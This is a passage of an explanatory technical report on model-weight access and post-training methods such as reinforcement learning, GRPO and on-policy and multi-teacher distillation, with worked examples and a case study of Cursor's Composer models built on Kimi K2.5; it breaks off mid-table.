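# Open-weight pre-training partnerships and the value of weight access for post-training

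## Model weights, stages of training and forms of access

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Training one from scratch costs more than most companies can spend, so many start with a model trained by another organisation and adapt it to their own work, such as writing code or reviewing contracts. A company that does this is a downstream developer, and the model it starts with is its base model.

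Some organisations publish their models for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own servers and sell access to them. Intermediate arrangements include training services, private contracts and projects in which companies train a model together. All these arrangements differ mainly in what downstream developers can do with the model's weights.

### Weights

Weights are the numbers a language model uses to calculate which token, a word or piece of a word, might come next. The model splits text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. It multiplies and adds these with its weights, layer after layer, until it has a score for every possible next token. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The architecture sets the order of the calculations, and the weights determine their results. This is why the Open Source Initiative, which maintains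 the standard definition of open-source software, defines weights as learned parameters "that overlay the model architecture". The terms "parameters" and "weights" are almost interchangeable, and a model's size is usually given as the number of parameters.

A company can change how a model behaves without changing its weights, by writing better instructions or building a better harness, the software that gives the model tools, context and instructions. A lasting change to the model itself requires changing its weights.

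Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each prediction. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights, of which 55 billion are active for any given token, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also has 55 billion active weights, out of a total of 550 billion, according to AWS News' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2026). The active count determines how much computation each token requires, but all the weights have to be in memory because the next token may go to different experts. A company that wants to run Ergo itself therefore needs memory for all 1.1 trillion weights, about 2.2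 terabytes at two bytes each.

### What each stage of training changes

Training starts from random weights. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. A formula called the loss function measures how wrong each prediction was. The training software then computes the gradient, which it uses to determine the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions.

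The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has documented the whole process for one model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training a model of 32 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages of 100 billion tokens each followed, one for mathematics, code and general knowledge and one for long documents, and then post-training. The whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with about 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $2.75 million. That figure excludes the research that produced the recipe, and the model is small compared with Ergo. Still, the proportions show that a downstream developer who starts from a finished base model avoids most of the training time and has to pay only for the training that follows.

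Continued pre-training trains a model further on next-token prediction, using different text, such as medical articles or a company's own code. Developers also call it mid-training when it falls between pre-training and post-training, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long inputs as the abilities it usually strengthens. The model can lose general skills as it learns the new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix general training data back in, which is easier for a developer who has the original data. Most continued pre-training uses a lot of text, but *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports gains from only a few hundred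 unlabelled samples.

Post-training shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce good responses to sample requests. A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a complete task, including any tool calls, without an answer to copy. A program, a person or another model scores the attempt, called a rollout, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the rollouts come from the current version of the model, the update is on-policy. Data from a person, another model or an older version of the model is off-policy, and supervised fine-tuning mostly uses off-policy data.

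Reinforcement learning tends to change fewer of a model's weights than supervised fine-tuning does. In the experiments of *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 70% of weights ended reinforcement learning at their initial values, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed most of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the difference more to the data than to the method. Supervised fine-tuning on a filtered selection of the model's own attempts left 69.4% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only 6.8% unchanged. The result suggests that training a model on its own attempts alters it less than training it on someone else's, although the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed.

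Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The software adds the adapter's output to that of the original layers. LoRA takes far less memory than full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a training service for open-weight models, supports only LoRA. The company believes it performs as well as full fine-tuning in many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. An adapter works only with the base model it was made for, so a developer who loses access to that model can no longer use the adapter.

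### Forms of access

The owner of a closed model does not release its weights. Customers use the model through a product or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send inputs to the owner's servers and receive outputs. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though the licence may set conditions.

That division is too coarse for what companies now sell. Bucknall and Trager (2023), writing with safety researchers in mind, separated the ability to sample from a model, fine-tune it, inspect its internals and modify them in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They also included access to background information such as training data. Commercial services have since come to offer intermediate levels of access. OpenAI trains tuned versions of its models on data that customers upload. Tinker leaves the training procedure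 to the customer. *Amazon Nova Forge*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, gives customers checkpoints of the closed Nova models, which are copies of the weights saved earlier in training. The table is ordered from least access to most.

| Form of access | What the customer can do | What the owner can still see, change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Send prompts, read outputs, build a harness | Traffic passes through its servers; it sets the terms and can retire the model |
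| Token probabilities | Also read how likely the model rated each token | The same; it can also limit or remove the probabilities |
| Uploading data to the owner's fine-tuning service | Supply examples or a scoring rule, pick a training method, set a few options | It holds the data and the tuned weights; it can change the limits, close the service or retire the tuned model |
| Training interface | Write the loss function and training loop, sample from the current model, apply updates | The operator runs the machines and chooses the models on offer; it cannot recall weights that the customer has downloaded |
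| Intermediate checkpoints | Start continued pre-training or post-training from an earlier state, mix in the owner's data | With Nova Forge, AWS controls which checkpoints it offers and the platform on which customers train |
| Private licence to the weights | Run and retrain a copy, within the contract | It sees what the contract obliges the customer to report; it can end the licence but must rely on the law to enforce that |
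| Downloadable weights | Run, inspect, retrain, compress or merge the model | It sees nothing if the customer uses its own machines; it can change the terms of later versions but cannot recall copies |
| Weights with data and code | Also rerun or alter any stage of training | The same as for downloadable weights |

Token probabilities are useful in addition to plain text because most reinforcement-learning methods compute their updates from them. The probabilities also help developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

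OpenAI is already exercising its right to withdraw fine-tuning access. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1. Customers will then still have their training data but will need another model to train on it.

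With a training interface, the owner of the base model and the operator of the machines can be different companies. Thinking Machines, for example, runs models that others have published. The customer's program runs on an ordinary computer and calls separate functions to compute gradients from the customer's data and loss function, apply them, sample from the updated model and save the result. Baseten offers much the same calls and also lets customers download their checkpoints. Nova Forge instead puts trained checkpoints in storage that AWS manages, from which customers can evaluate them or run them on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*.

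Private licences are the hardest form of access to document because companies rarely publish them. Some public licences require certain companies to obtain a private one. For example, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, requires a separate agreement from larger companies that sell access to Kimi K3, according to Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026).

Forms of access lower in the table do not always include everything offered by those above them. Nova Forge supplies early checkpoints and a share of Amazon's curated training data, while many publishers of open weights release only a finished model. Ettinger and colleagues note, for instance, that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B has no public base version. A developer who wants to train on a large body of specialist text may therefore find a closed model more suitable at that stage than a downloaded one.

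### Open weights and open source

The last two rows of the table show the difference between open weights and open source, which company announcements often blur. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires an open-source AI system to come with its parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most downloadable models don't meet this definition. Lambert classifies Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as open-weight and Olmo as open-source, with Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia releases much but not all of their data.

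The definition requires information about the training data but lets developers withhold data they cannot legally share. Schneier (2024) argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that this makes no sense, because training data is the source code of a neural network. Olmo 3 is one of very few models that qualify as open source by his standard.

When a model's training data is secret, downstream developers have more difficulty preventing forgetting, and they also can't rule out that the data contained benchmark questions. If it did, they can mistake the model's recall for improvement. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which such contamination made spurious rewards in reinforcement learning seem as effective as true ones.

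### What researchers do with weights

The fullest evidence on how people use weights comes from academic papers. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied eight families of open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For each family, they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, about 550 in all, and looked for passages showing how the researchers had used the model. They kept the 258 papers whose use of the model required the weights, all from 2019 to 2024. For comparison, they checked about 200 papers on closed models and found 137 that used one.

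They sorted what they found into eight uses:

- **Five need the weights:** continued pre-training, compressing a model, combining it with another, testing it on particular hardware, and a catch-all of other modifications.
- **Two mostly need them:** fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, which closed APIs allow only in limited form.
- **One does not:** prompting.

Fine-tuning was the most common use in the open-model sample, appearing in 67% of papers. Examination and compression each appeared in 27%, and continued pre-training in only 8%, probably because it takes more data and computing power than most researchers have. Prompting was almost the only use in the closed-model papers. The CSET team had to search separately for papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and found eight.

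These percentages cover only papers selected because their work needed weights, so they cannot show how common that need is. Universities contributed to 87% of the papers, and companies that tune a model for a product seldom publish what they did. The models were also small by current standards, mostly between 7 and 70 billion weights, and can fit on one chip or a small cluster, whereas Ergo's weights require more hardware.

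A further limit, more important here, is that Miller and colleagues judged what closed models allow by OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which capped uploads at 512 megabytes and offered few settings. They acknowledge that owners could in theory grant much more access through an API, but that concerns about intellectual property and revenue discourage them. AWS has since begun selling continued pre-training on closed Nova models, a use that the study listed among those that need the weights. Tinker lets customers use custom loss functions, which OpenAI's service lacked, on machines they don't manage. Testing a model on one's own hardware will always require a copy of the weights, but much of the rest now depends on what an owner or operator chooses to offer. It remains unclear whether a company building a product on a model needs to possess the weights or only to control how training updates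 them.

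## What an on-policy update needs from the model

Reinforcement learning needs closer access to a model than other kinds of post-training do, because the model being trained also produces the training data. Every update changes the model, and the next rollouts should come from the changed version. A developer therefore has to alternate between sampling and training, and only some of that process is possible without access to the weights.

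### One reinforcement-learning step

A single step has six parts:

1. Sampling servers load the current weights and generate several rollouts for each task, recording the probability of every token they pick.
2. Each rollout receives a score, called its reward.
3. The training software turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than a baseline, such as the average reward for that task.
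4. The software computes the gradient of the log-probability of each sampled token, meaning how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower it, and multiplies this by the advantage.
5. It moves the weights a small distance in the resulting direction.
6. It copies the new weights to the sampling servers, and the next step begins.

The calculation in part 4 is an estimate of the policy gradient:

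∇J = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here J is the expected reward, x is a task, y is a rollout, A is its advantage, and π(y | x) is the probability that the current model produces that rollout. E is an average over the rollouts the model produces. The expected reward is a sum over all possible rollouts, which are too many to list. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so using the logarithm turns the gradient of this sum into an average that a limited number of samples can estimate. The formula doesn't use the gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from a test suite, a human grader or anything else that returns a number.

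Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to compute the advantage. The model attempts the same task several times, and the software compares each reward r with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt gets −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

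A company with text-only access can do the first three parts, except for recording token probabilities. It can send tasks to a closed model, collect the answers, score them and compare the scores. This lets it search for better prompts or collect good answers for training another model, but it cannot compute the gradient, which is part 4. The gradient describes how the likelihood of each token would change if the weights changed, and even an API that returns token probabilities gives only the likelihood itself. Computing the gradient requires working backwards through all the model's layers, and parts 5 and 6 then replace the weights. A training interface can carry out these operations for a customer who never holds a copy of the weights, so the update requires control over the operations but not possession of the weights.

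### A worked example

Suppose a model picks tool A with probability 0.25 and tool B with probability 0.75. Tool A solves the task and gets a reward of 1, tool B gets 0, and the baseline is the average reward, 0.25. Training changes the model's logits, which are its scores for the two tools, and the probabilities change with them.

Raising A's logit slightly raises the log-probability of A at a rate of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and lowers that of B at a rate of 0.25. When the model picks A, the advantage is 0.75, so the sample contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 to the gradient on A's logit. When it picks B, the advantage is −0.25, and the sample contributes −0.25 × −0.25 = 0.0625. Weighted by how often each choice occurs, the expected gradient is:

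0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625 = 0.1875

The gradient is 0.1875 on A's logit and −0.1875 on B's. A quarter of each comes from the failed attempts, which push the model away from B. A step of size 1 on both logits narrows the gap between them by 0.375 and raises the probability of A from 0.25 to about 0.327. In a real model, the software carries the gradient back from the logits to the weights, and this choice of tool would be one of thousands of tokens.

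### Reusing old rollouts

After that step, the model would pick tool A 32.7% of the time, but A appears in only 25% of the rollouts already collected. The software can correct for this by giving each sample an importance weight, which is the new probability of its choice divided by the old one. Samples of A get a weight of 0.327 / 0.25, or about 1.31, and samples of B get 0.673 / 0.75, or about 0.90. The weighted batch then has the same proportions of A and B as the new model would produce.

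This works well for a single choice, but over a long rollout the weights multiply. A rollout with ten such choices has a weight of about 14.5 if the model picked A every time and about 0.34 if it picked B every time. The average weight over all rollouts stays at 1, but a few rollouts come to dominate the estimate. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 old rollouts with 100 such choices each are about as informative as 46 fresh ones.

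Rollouts of hundreds of turns are now ordinary. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. Instruction-following tasks took a median of two minutes and one turn, and software engineering tasks 93 minutes and 249 turns. Over 249 turns, a 1% increase per turn compounds to a weight of about 12, and a 1% decrease to about 0.08.

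Training software usually applies the importance weights token by token and caps large ones, which makes the gradient less noisy but slightly biased. Using only fresh rollouts would avoid the problem, but expensive chips would sit idle while training waited for the longest rollout in each batch. Some developers, including Cursor with its Composer coding models, therefore sample and train at the same time and accept rollouts from slightly older versions of the model.

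### When sampling and training disagree

Developers usually sample with one program, built for fast generation, and train with another, built for computing gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they hold identical weights. Computers round each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That order depends on how each program divides its work. Sampling software may also store the weights in fewer bits to save memory. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can make the router choose a different expert, which makes the outputs differ much more.

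As a result, rollouts that a developer believes to be on-policy are slightly off-policy before any update. If the sampler gave tool A a probability of 0.25 and the training program calculates 0.26, the importance weight is 1.04 instead of 1.

One remedy is to measure the disagreement and correct for it. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a loss function that treats the sampling and training programs' versions of the model as two different policies and weights each token accordingly. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar token-level weight. Both corrections need the probabilities at which the tokens were sampled, which a text-only service does not return.

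Removing the causes is better still, but a developer needs control of both programs to do it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its model to tolerate having most of its weights rounded to four bits, then samples rollouts with the same four-bit weights it uses in the finished product. DeepSeek's servers also save each token as they generate it, so that if a server fails partway through a rollout, the rollout can continue from the last saved token. Restarting it instead would skew the training data toward short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write them. A customer who rents sampling from an outside service may not know how the service handles interruptions.

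### Does on-policy training forget less?

All this work is worthwhile only if on-policy data makes a better model. The best-known argument that it does is that on-policy training causes less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained some copies with supervised fine-tuning and others on the same prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward based only on success. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six general benchmarks. As the new skill improved, general scores barely changed with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

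Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict the loss and settled on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the tuned model. KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P · log(P / Q)

The divergence between the old and new model is zero when the two are identical, and about 0.014 in the tool example. Measured on the new task, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

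To find out why reinforcement learning kept the divergence low, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two were on-policy, meaning they trained on the model's own samples, and two used fixed data. In each pair, only one method learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods preserved old skills better, including the one that didn't learn from wrong answers. The intuitive explanation is that a model can only sample answers to which it already assigns some probability, so training on them shifts probability among nearby options.

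Two further experiments show that off-policy data can cause as little forgetting as on-policy data if it is already close to what the model would produce. In the image classifier, the researchers could work out which correct labels required the smallest change in the model, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also ran supervised training on answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and this matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. On-policy sampling is valuable because it finds such answers without anyone having to know them in advance.

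*RL's Razor* also casts doubt on the previous section's observation that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format too coarse to register very small changes. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, performance was identical, but no weights were left unchanged.

Later work supports the comparison with supervised fine-tuning but not the stronger claim that reinforcement learning is safe from forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on five recent tasks, one after another. They measured accuracy on each task immediately after training on it and again after the final task.

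| Method | Average accuracy just after each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Continual policy optimisation, their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Many reinforcement-learning programs penalise the model for moving away from its earlier version, but measure that movement on the current task. Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the model moves on earlier tasks, and that the two measurements agree only when the tasks are similar. Their method records which weights moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. A training service that accepts only loss functions based on token probabilities could not run this method, because the penalty applies to individual weights.

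In the small experiments of *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), supervised fine-tuning and an on-policy method moved the model almost equally far by a different measure of distance, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance after supervised fine-tuning and 95% after the on-policy method. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model forgets. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that supervised fine-tuning can do damage even when every example is correct, because the model also learns the examples' style, and this can disturb earlier predictions. The proof covers only a simple one-token classifier.

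On-policy training can also make a model lose solutions within the task being trained. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes this loss under GRPO and reports that replaying earlier successful rollouts better preserved the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts. Those rollouts come from older versions of the model, so this remedy adds some off-policy data.

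### On-policy distillation

A reward says whether a rollout succeeded but not which of its thousands of tokens made the difference. On-policy distillation gives the model more detailed feedback. The model in training, called the student, generates a rollout, and a stronger model, the teacher, reports how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens. The advantage of a token is then:

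A = log π(teacher) − log π(student)

Suppose that in the earlier example a teacher would pick tool A with probability 0.90 and tool B with probability 0.10. When the student picks A, the advantage is log(0.90 / 0.25), or about 1.28. When it picks B, the advantage is log(0.10 / 0.75), or about −2.01. Every token gets a score like this, so the method needs no separate reward. On average the method minimises the KL divergence from student to teacher, which is called the reverse KL because it averages over the student's choices, whereas the forward KL averages over the teacher's.

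On-policy distillation has to change the student's weights, but the teacher only has to return probabilities for the tokens it is given. An API that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities, but a closed model could in principle serve as the teacher if its API returned them for text the customer supplied and its tokens matched the student's.

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the method takes little compute. The company started with a Qwen3-8B-Base model that scored 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, after supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. The article extrapolates that supervised fine-tuning would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether one counts the compute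 used to generate the teacher's answers. It also cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team, which reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. The supervised fine-tuning figure is an estimate, and Thinking Machines sells a training interface suited to this method, but the Qwen results also favor on-policy distillation.

A second experiment is closer to what a downstream developer might do. Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that could answer questions about the company. Training Qwen3-8B on internal documents alone raised its score on such questions from 18% to 43% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. When the company mixed in 30% general chat data, the scores were 36% and 79%. It then ran on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which raised the scores to 41% and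 83%. A developer who wants to repair a model this way has to keep access to the earlier version.

The company also ran supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers. This should have changed nothing, but instruction-following still got worse. The company suggested that any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on the batch changes the model and makes the remaining answers off-policy. A stored set of samples therefore can't replace repeated sampling from the current model.

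In the experiments of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students learned a new procedure well enough to get more than 95% of rollouts exactly right, but they did not get beyond about 30% when the answers depended on facts they had never seen. The students spread their probability over candidates they could not tell apart, and the teacher's scores were not enough to fix that. Thinking Machines trained on documents first and distilled afterwards, which fits this result.

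On-policy distillation also depends on the teacher. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, for distillation to succeed, the student and teacher should reason in compatible ways, and the teacher should have abilities that the student's training did not already cover. A teacher with a high benchmark score may still lack such abilities. Some developers avoid the need for a stronger teacher by using the student itself with extra information in its prompt. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that this self-distillation can move the model further from its starting point than reinforcement learning would for the same success rate, even though all the rollouts are on-policy. The paper predicts more forgetting as a result.

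### Several teachers

Training one model on mathematics, coding and conversation together is difficult because progress in one area can undo progress in another. Developers now use multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) instead. They train several copies of a model, each in a single field, and distil all of them into one student.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Xiaomi developed with Peking University. Supervised fine-tuning first produces a common starting model. Separate teams can then use reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into specialist teachers, each team with its own rewards and software. In the last stage, the student starts again from the common model and attempts tasks from every field, and the teacher for each task's field scores the student's output token by token. The teachers only score text, so they can run as separate services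 alongside the training program, and they added almost nothing to the training time.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with specialists in mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering. They scored the student on a scale where 0 is the starting model's performance and 1 means matching every specialist.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.937 |
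| Reinforcement learning on all fields together | 0.882 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.857 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 0.775 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.328 |

The same process on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights, produced a student that matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks.

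Other developers adopted the approach within months. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with it, and Lambert adds Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models. DeepSeek used more than ten teacher models, Motif 3 was trained with seven, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, each with 250 billion weights. The twelve do not fit on the training chips together, so the software keeps them in ordinary memory and loads one at a time.

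These projects differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. Motif 3's developers used only the probability the teacher gave to the token that the student had picked. DeepSeek's developers found that such estimates were noisy and often made training unstable, so they compared the teacher's and student's full distributions over more than 100,000 possible tokens at every position. To save space, they stored the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recalculated the teacher's distribution when they needed it, which is practical only for someone who holds the teacher's weights.

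Specialists made from the same model also tend to be better teachers. Ma and colleagues found that a shared origin was critical for stable training. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) proposes checking how many of the teacher's most likely next tokens are also among the student's. When few are, the student has trouble using the teacher's scores. A downstream developer who can branch and retrain one base model many times can produce such teachers, but one who can only query an unrelated model can't control how well it matches the student.

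### Where off-policy data does as well

Comparisons between on-policy and off-policy training often change several things at once, such as the data source, the loss function and the learning rate. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied these separately. They distilled 8-billion-weight Llama models into 1-billion-weight students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The best on-policy setting averaged 72% and the best off-policy setting 73%. With the forward KL, results stayed between 71% and 73% regardless of the source of the rollouts. With the reverse KL, they ranged from 35% to 72%, and using the student's own rollouts helped.

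Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, as did the share of weights that barely moved. At the lower of two rates, scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points with both kinds of data. Piskorz and colleagues found one consistent benefit of on-policy data, better results on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but it did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. Their experiments concern distillation, where a teacher supplies the feedback in both cases, so they do not directly contradict *RL's Razor*, but they suggest that some of the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning comes from how researchers configured the two.

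*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), by Xie, Friedman and colleagues at Apple and Duke University, reached a similar conclusion about distilling several specialists. The team tested four models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. When they chose the learning rate separately for each method and trained only on successful teacher answers, supervised fine-tuning transferred about as much of the specialists' skill as MOPD did. For the 8-billion-weight model, fine-tuning took 26 GPU-hours on one set of tasks and 18 on another, compared with 383 and 416 for MOPD. These figures exclude the one-off compute used to generate the teachers' answers. Student rollouts accounted for nearly all of MOPD's extra time.

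Xie and colleagues then repeated four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation. In the one closest to their own set-up, the published scores were 31.2 for the on-policy method and 25.7 for supervised fine-tuning. With filtered answers and better settings, the scores were 32.6 and 32.1. The advantage shrank in all four comparisons but did not always disappear. The 0.824 that Ma and colleagues report for supervised fine-tuning therefore looks low, since it is unclear how carefully they tuned it. But their models were much larger, and nobody has repeated the careful comparison at that size. Developers are also split. Microsoft used supervised fine-tuning for this stage of MAI-Thinking-1, as did StepFun for Step 3.5 Flash.

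On-policy data had a clearer benefit when the teachers were larger than the student. With 8-billion-parameter teachers and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, supervised fine-tuning transferred 99% of the teachers' gains on a set of agent tasks, compared with 73% for MOPD. But supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on other tasks by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for MOPD. A company that needs a model for one narrow job might accept the 14.8-point drop, but one building a general assistant probably would not.

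Specialists trained from the same model can also be combined by merging their weights directly, which takes even less compute. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took five specialists made from one 30-billion-weight Qwen model and measured how each one's weights differed from the original. They randomly dropped some of these differences and added a fifth of each of the rest to the original model. The original averaged 58.1 across 19 benchmarks. The merged model scored 67.6 with no further training, about what the original reached after 200 updates of multi-teacher distillation. After another 50 updates, the merged model scored 69.8, close to the 70.9 average from using the best specialist in each field. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates the combined weights layer by layer from a few hundred answers generated by the teachers. Merging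 is less dependable in small models. Xie and colleagues found that it preserved 99% of the specialists' gains at 8 billion weights but 87% at 1.7 billion.

These methods need different kinds of access to the model in training and to the teacher:

| Method | Access to the model in training | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers | Weight updates; an upload service is enough | Text |
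| Reinforcement learning | Sampling from the current weights, token probabilities, weight updates | None, only a way to score rollouts |
| On-policy distillation on sampled tokens | The same as for reinforcement learning | Probabilities for the student's tokens |
| On-policy distillation on full distributions | The same, plus the full distribution at each position | The full distribution at each position, in practice its weights |
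| Merging | The original weights | The weights of specialists made from the same model |

The first row suggests that companies without access to the weights can get much of what on-policy distillation achieves from an ordinary fine-tuning service, provided a model with the desired skills already exists. The specialists whose answers Xie and colleagues used had learned their skills through reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning then copied those skills with little compute. A company that wants a model to do something no available model does well has no such teacher, and needs the full reinforcement learning loop to make one.

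## Cursor's Composer models, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents write and change software. Its models Composer 2 (March 2026) and Composer 2.5 (May 2026) both start from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model pre-trained by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor ran the full reinforcement learning loop on that model. It has described the training in unusual detail, so readers can check, for most steps, whether Cursor needed the weights.

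### From reselling models to training one

Cursor sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI long before it had its own, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Both companies now also sell popular coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, so they compete with Cursor as well as supplying it.

Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, gave a technical reason for the change in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He compared a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space. Cursor needs only one skill, software engineering inside its own product, and a model whose space is all used for that skill can be smaller and cheaper to run. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies and worked on Composer, added that prompts are a limited way to explain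 a product's tools to a model, and that training can build in that knowledge.

Cursor worked backwards through the usual training stages. Composer 1 relied on reinforcement learning alone, and Composer 2 added continued pre-training before that step. Cassano said that starting with pre-training would have delayed a useful product for a very long time. He also said that Cursor had tens of thousands of chips, while the big labs have millions. He hoped that later versions would use Cursor's own base model, and the company has since begun training one with SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026.

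### Choosing the base model

Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any token. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor chose it from several open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, using three tests:

- **Coding knowledge.** Cursor found moments when an earlier Composer had to look something up in a library's source code or on the web, and turned them into questions.
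- **State tracking.** The model had to reproduce a file after a long series of edits. The score is the average number of characters by which it was off.
- **Prediction of unseen code.** Cursor added up the negative log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of Cursor's own private code. A lower total means better prediction, and no candidate could have trained on the code.

| Model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
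|---|---|---|---|
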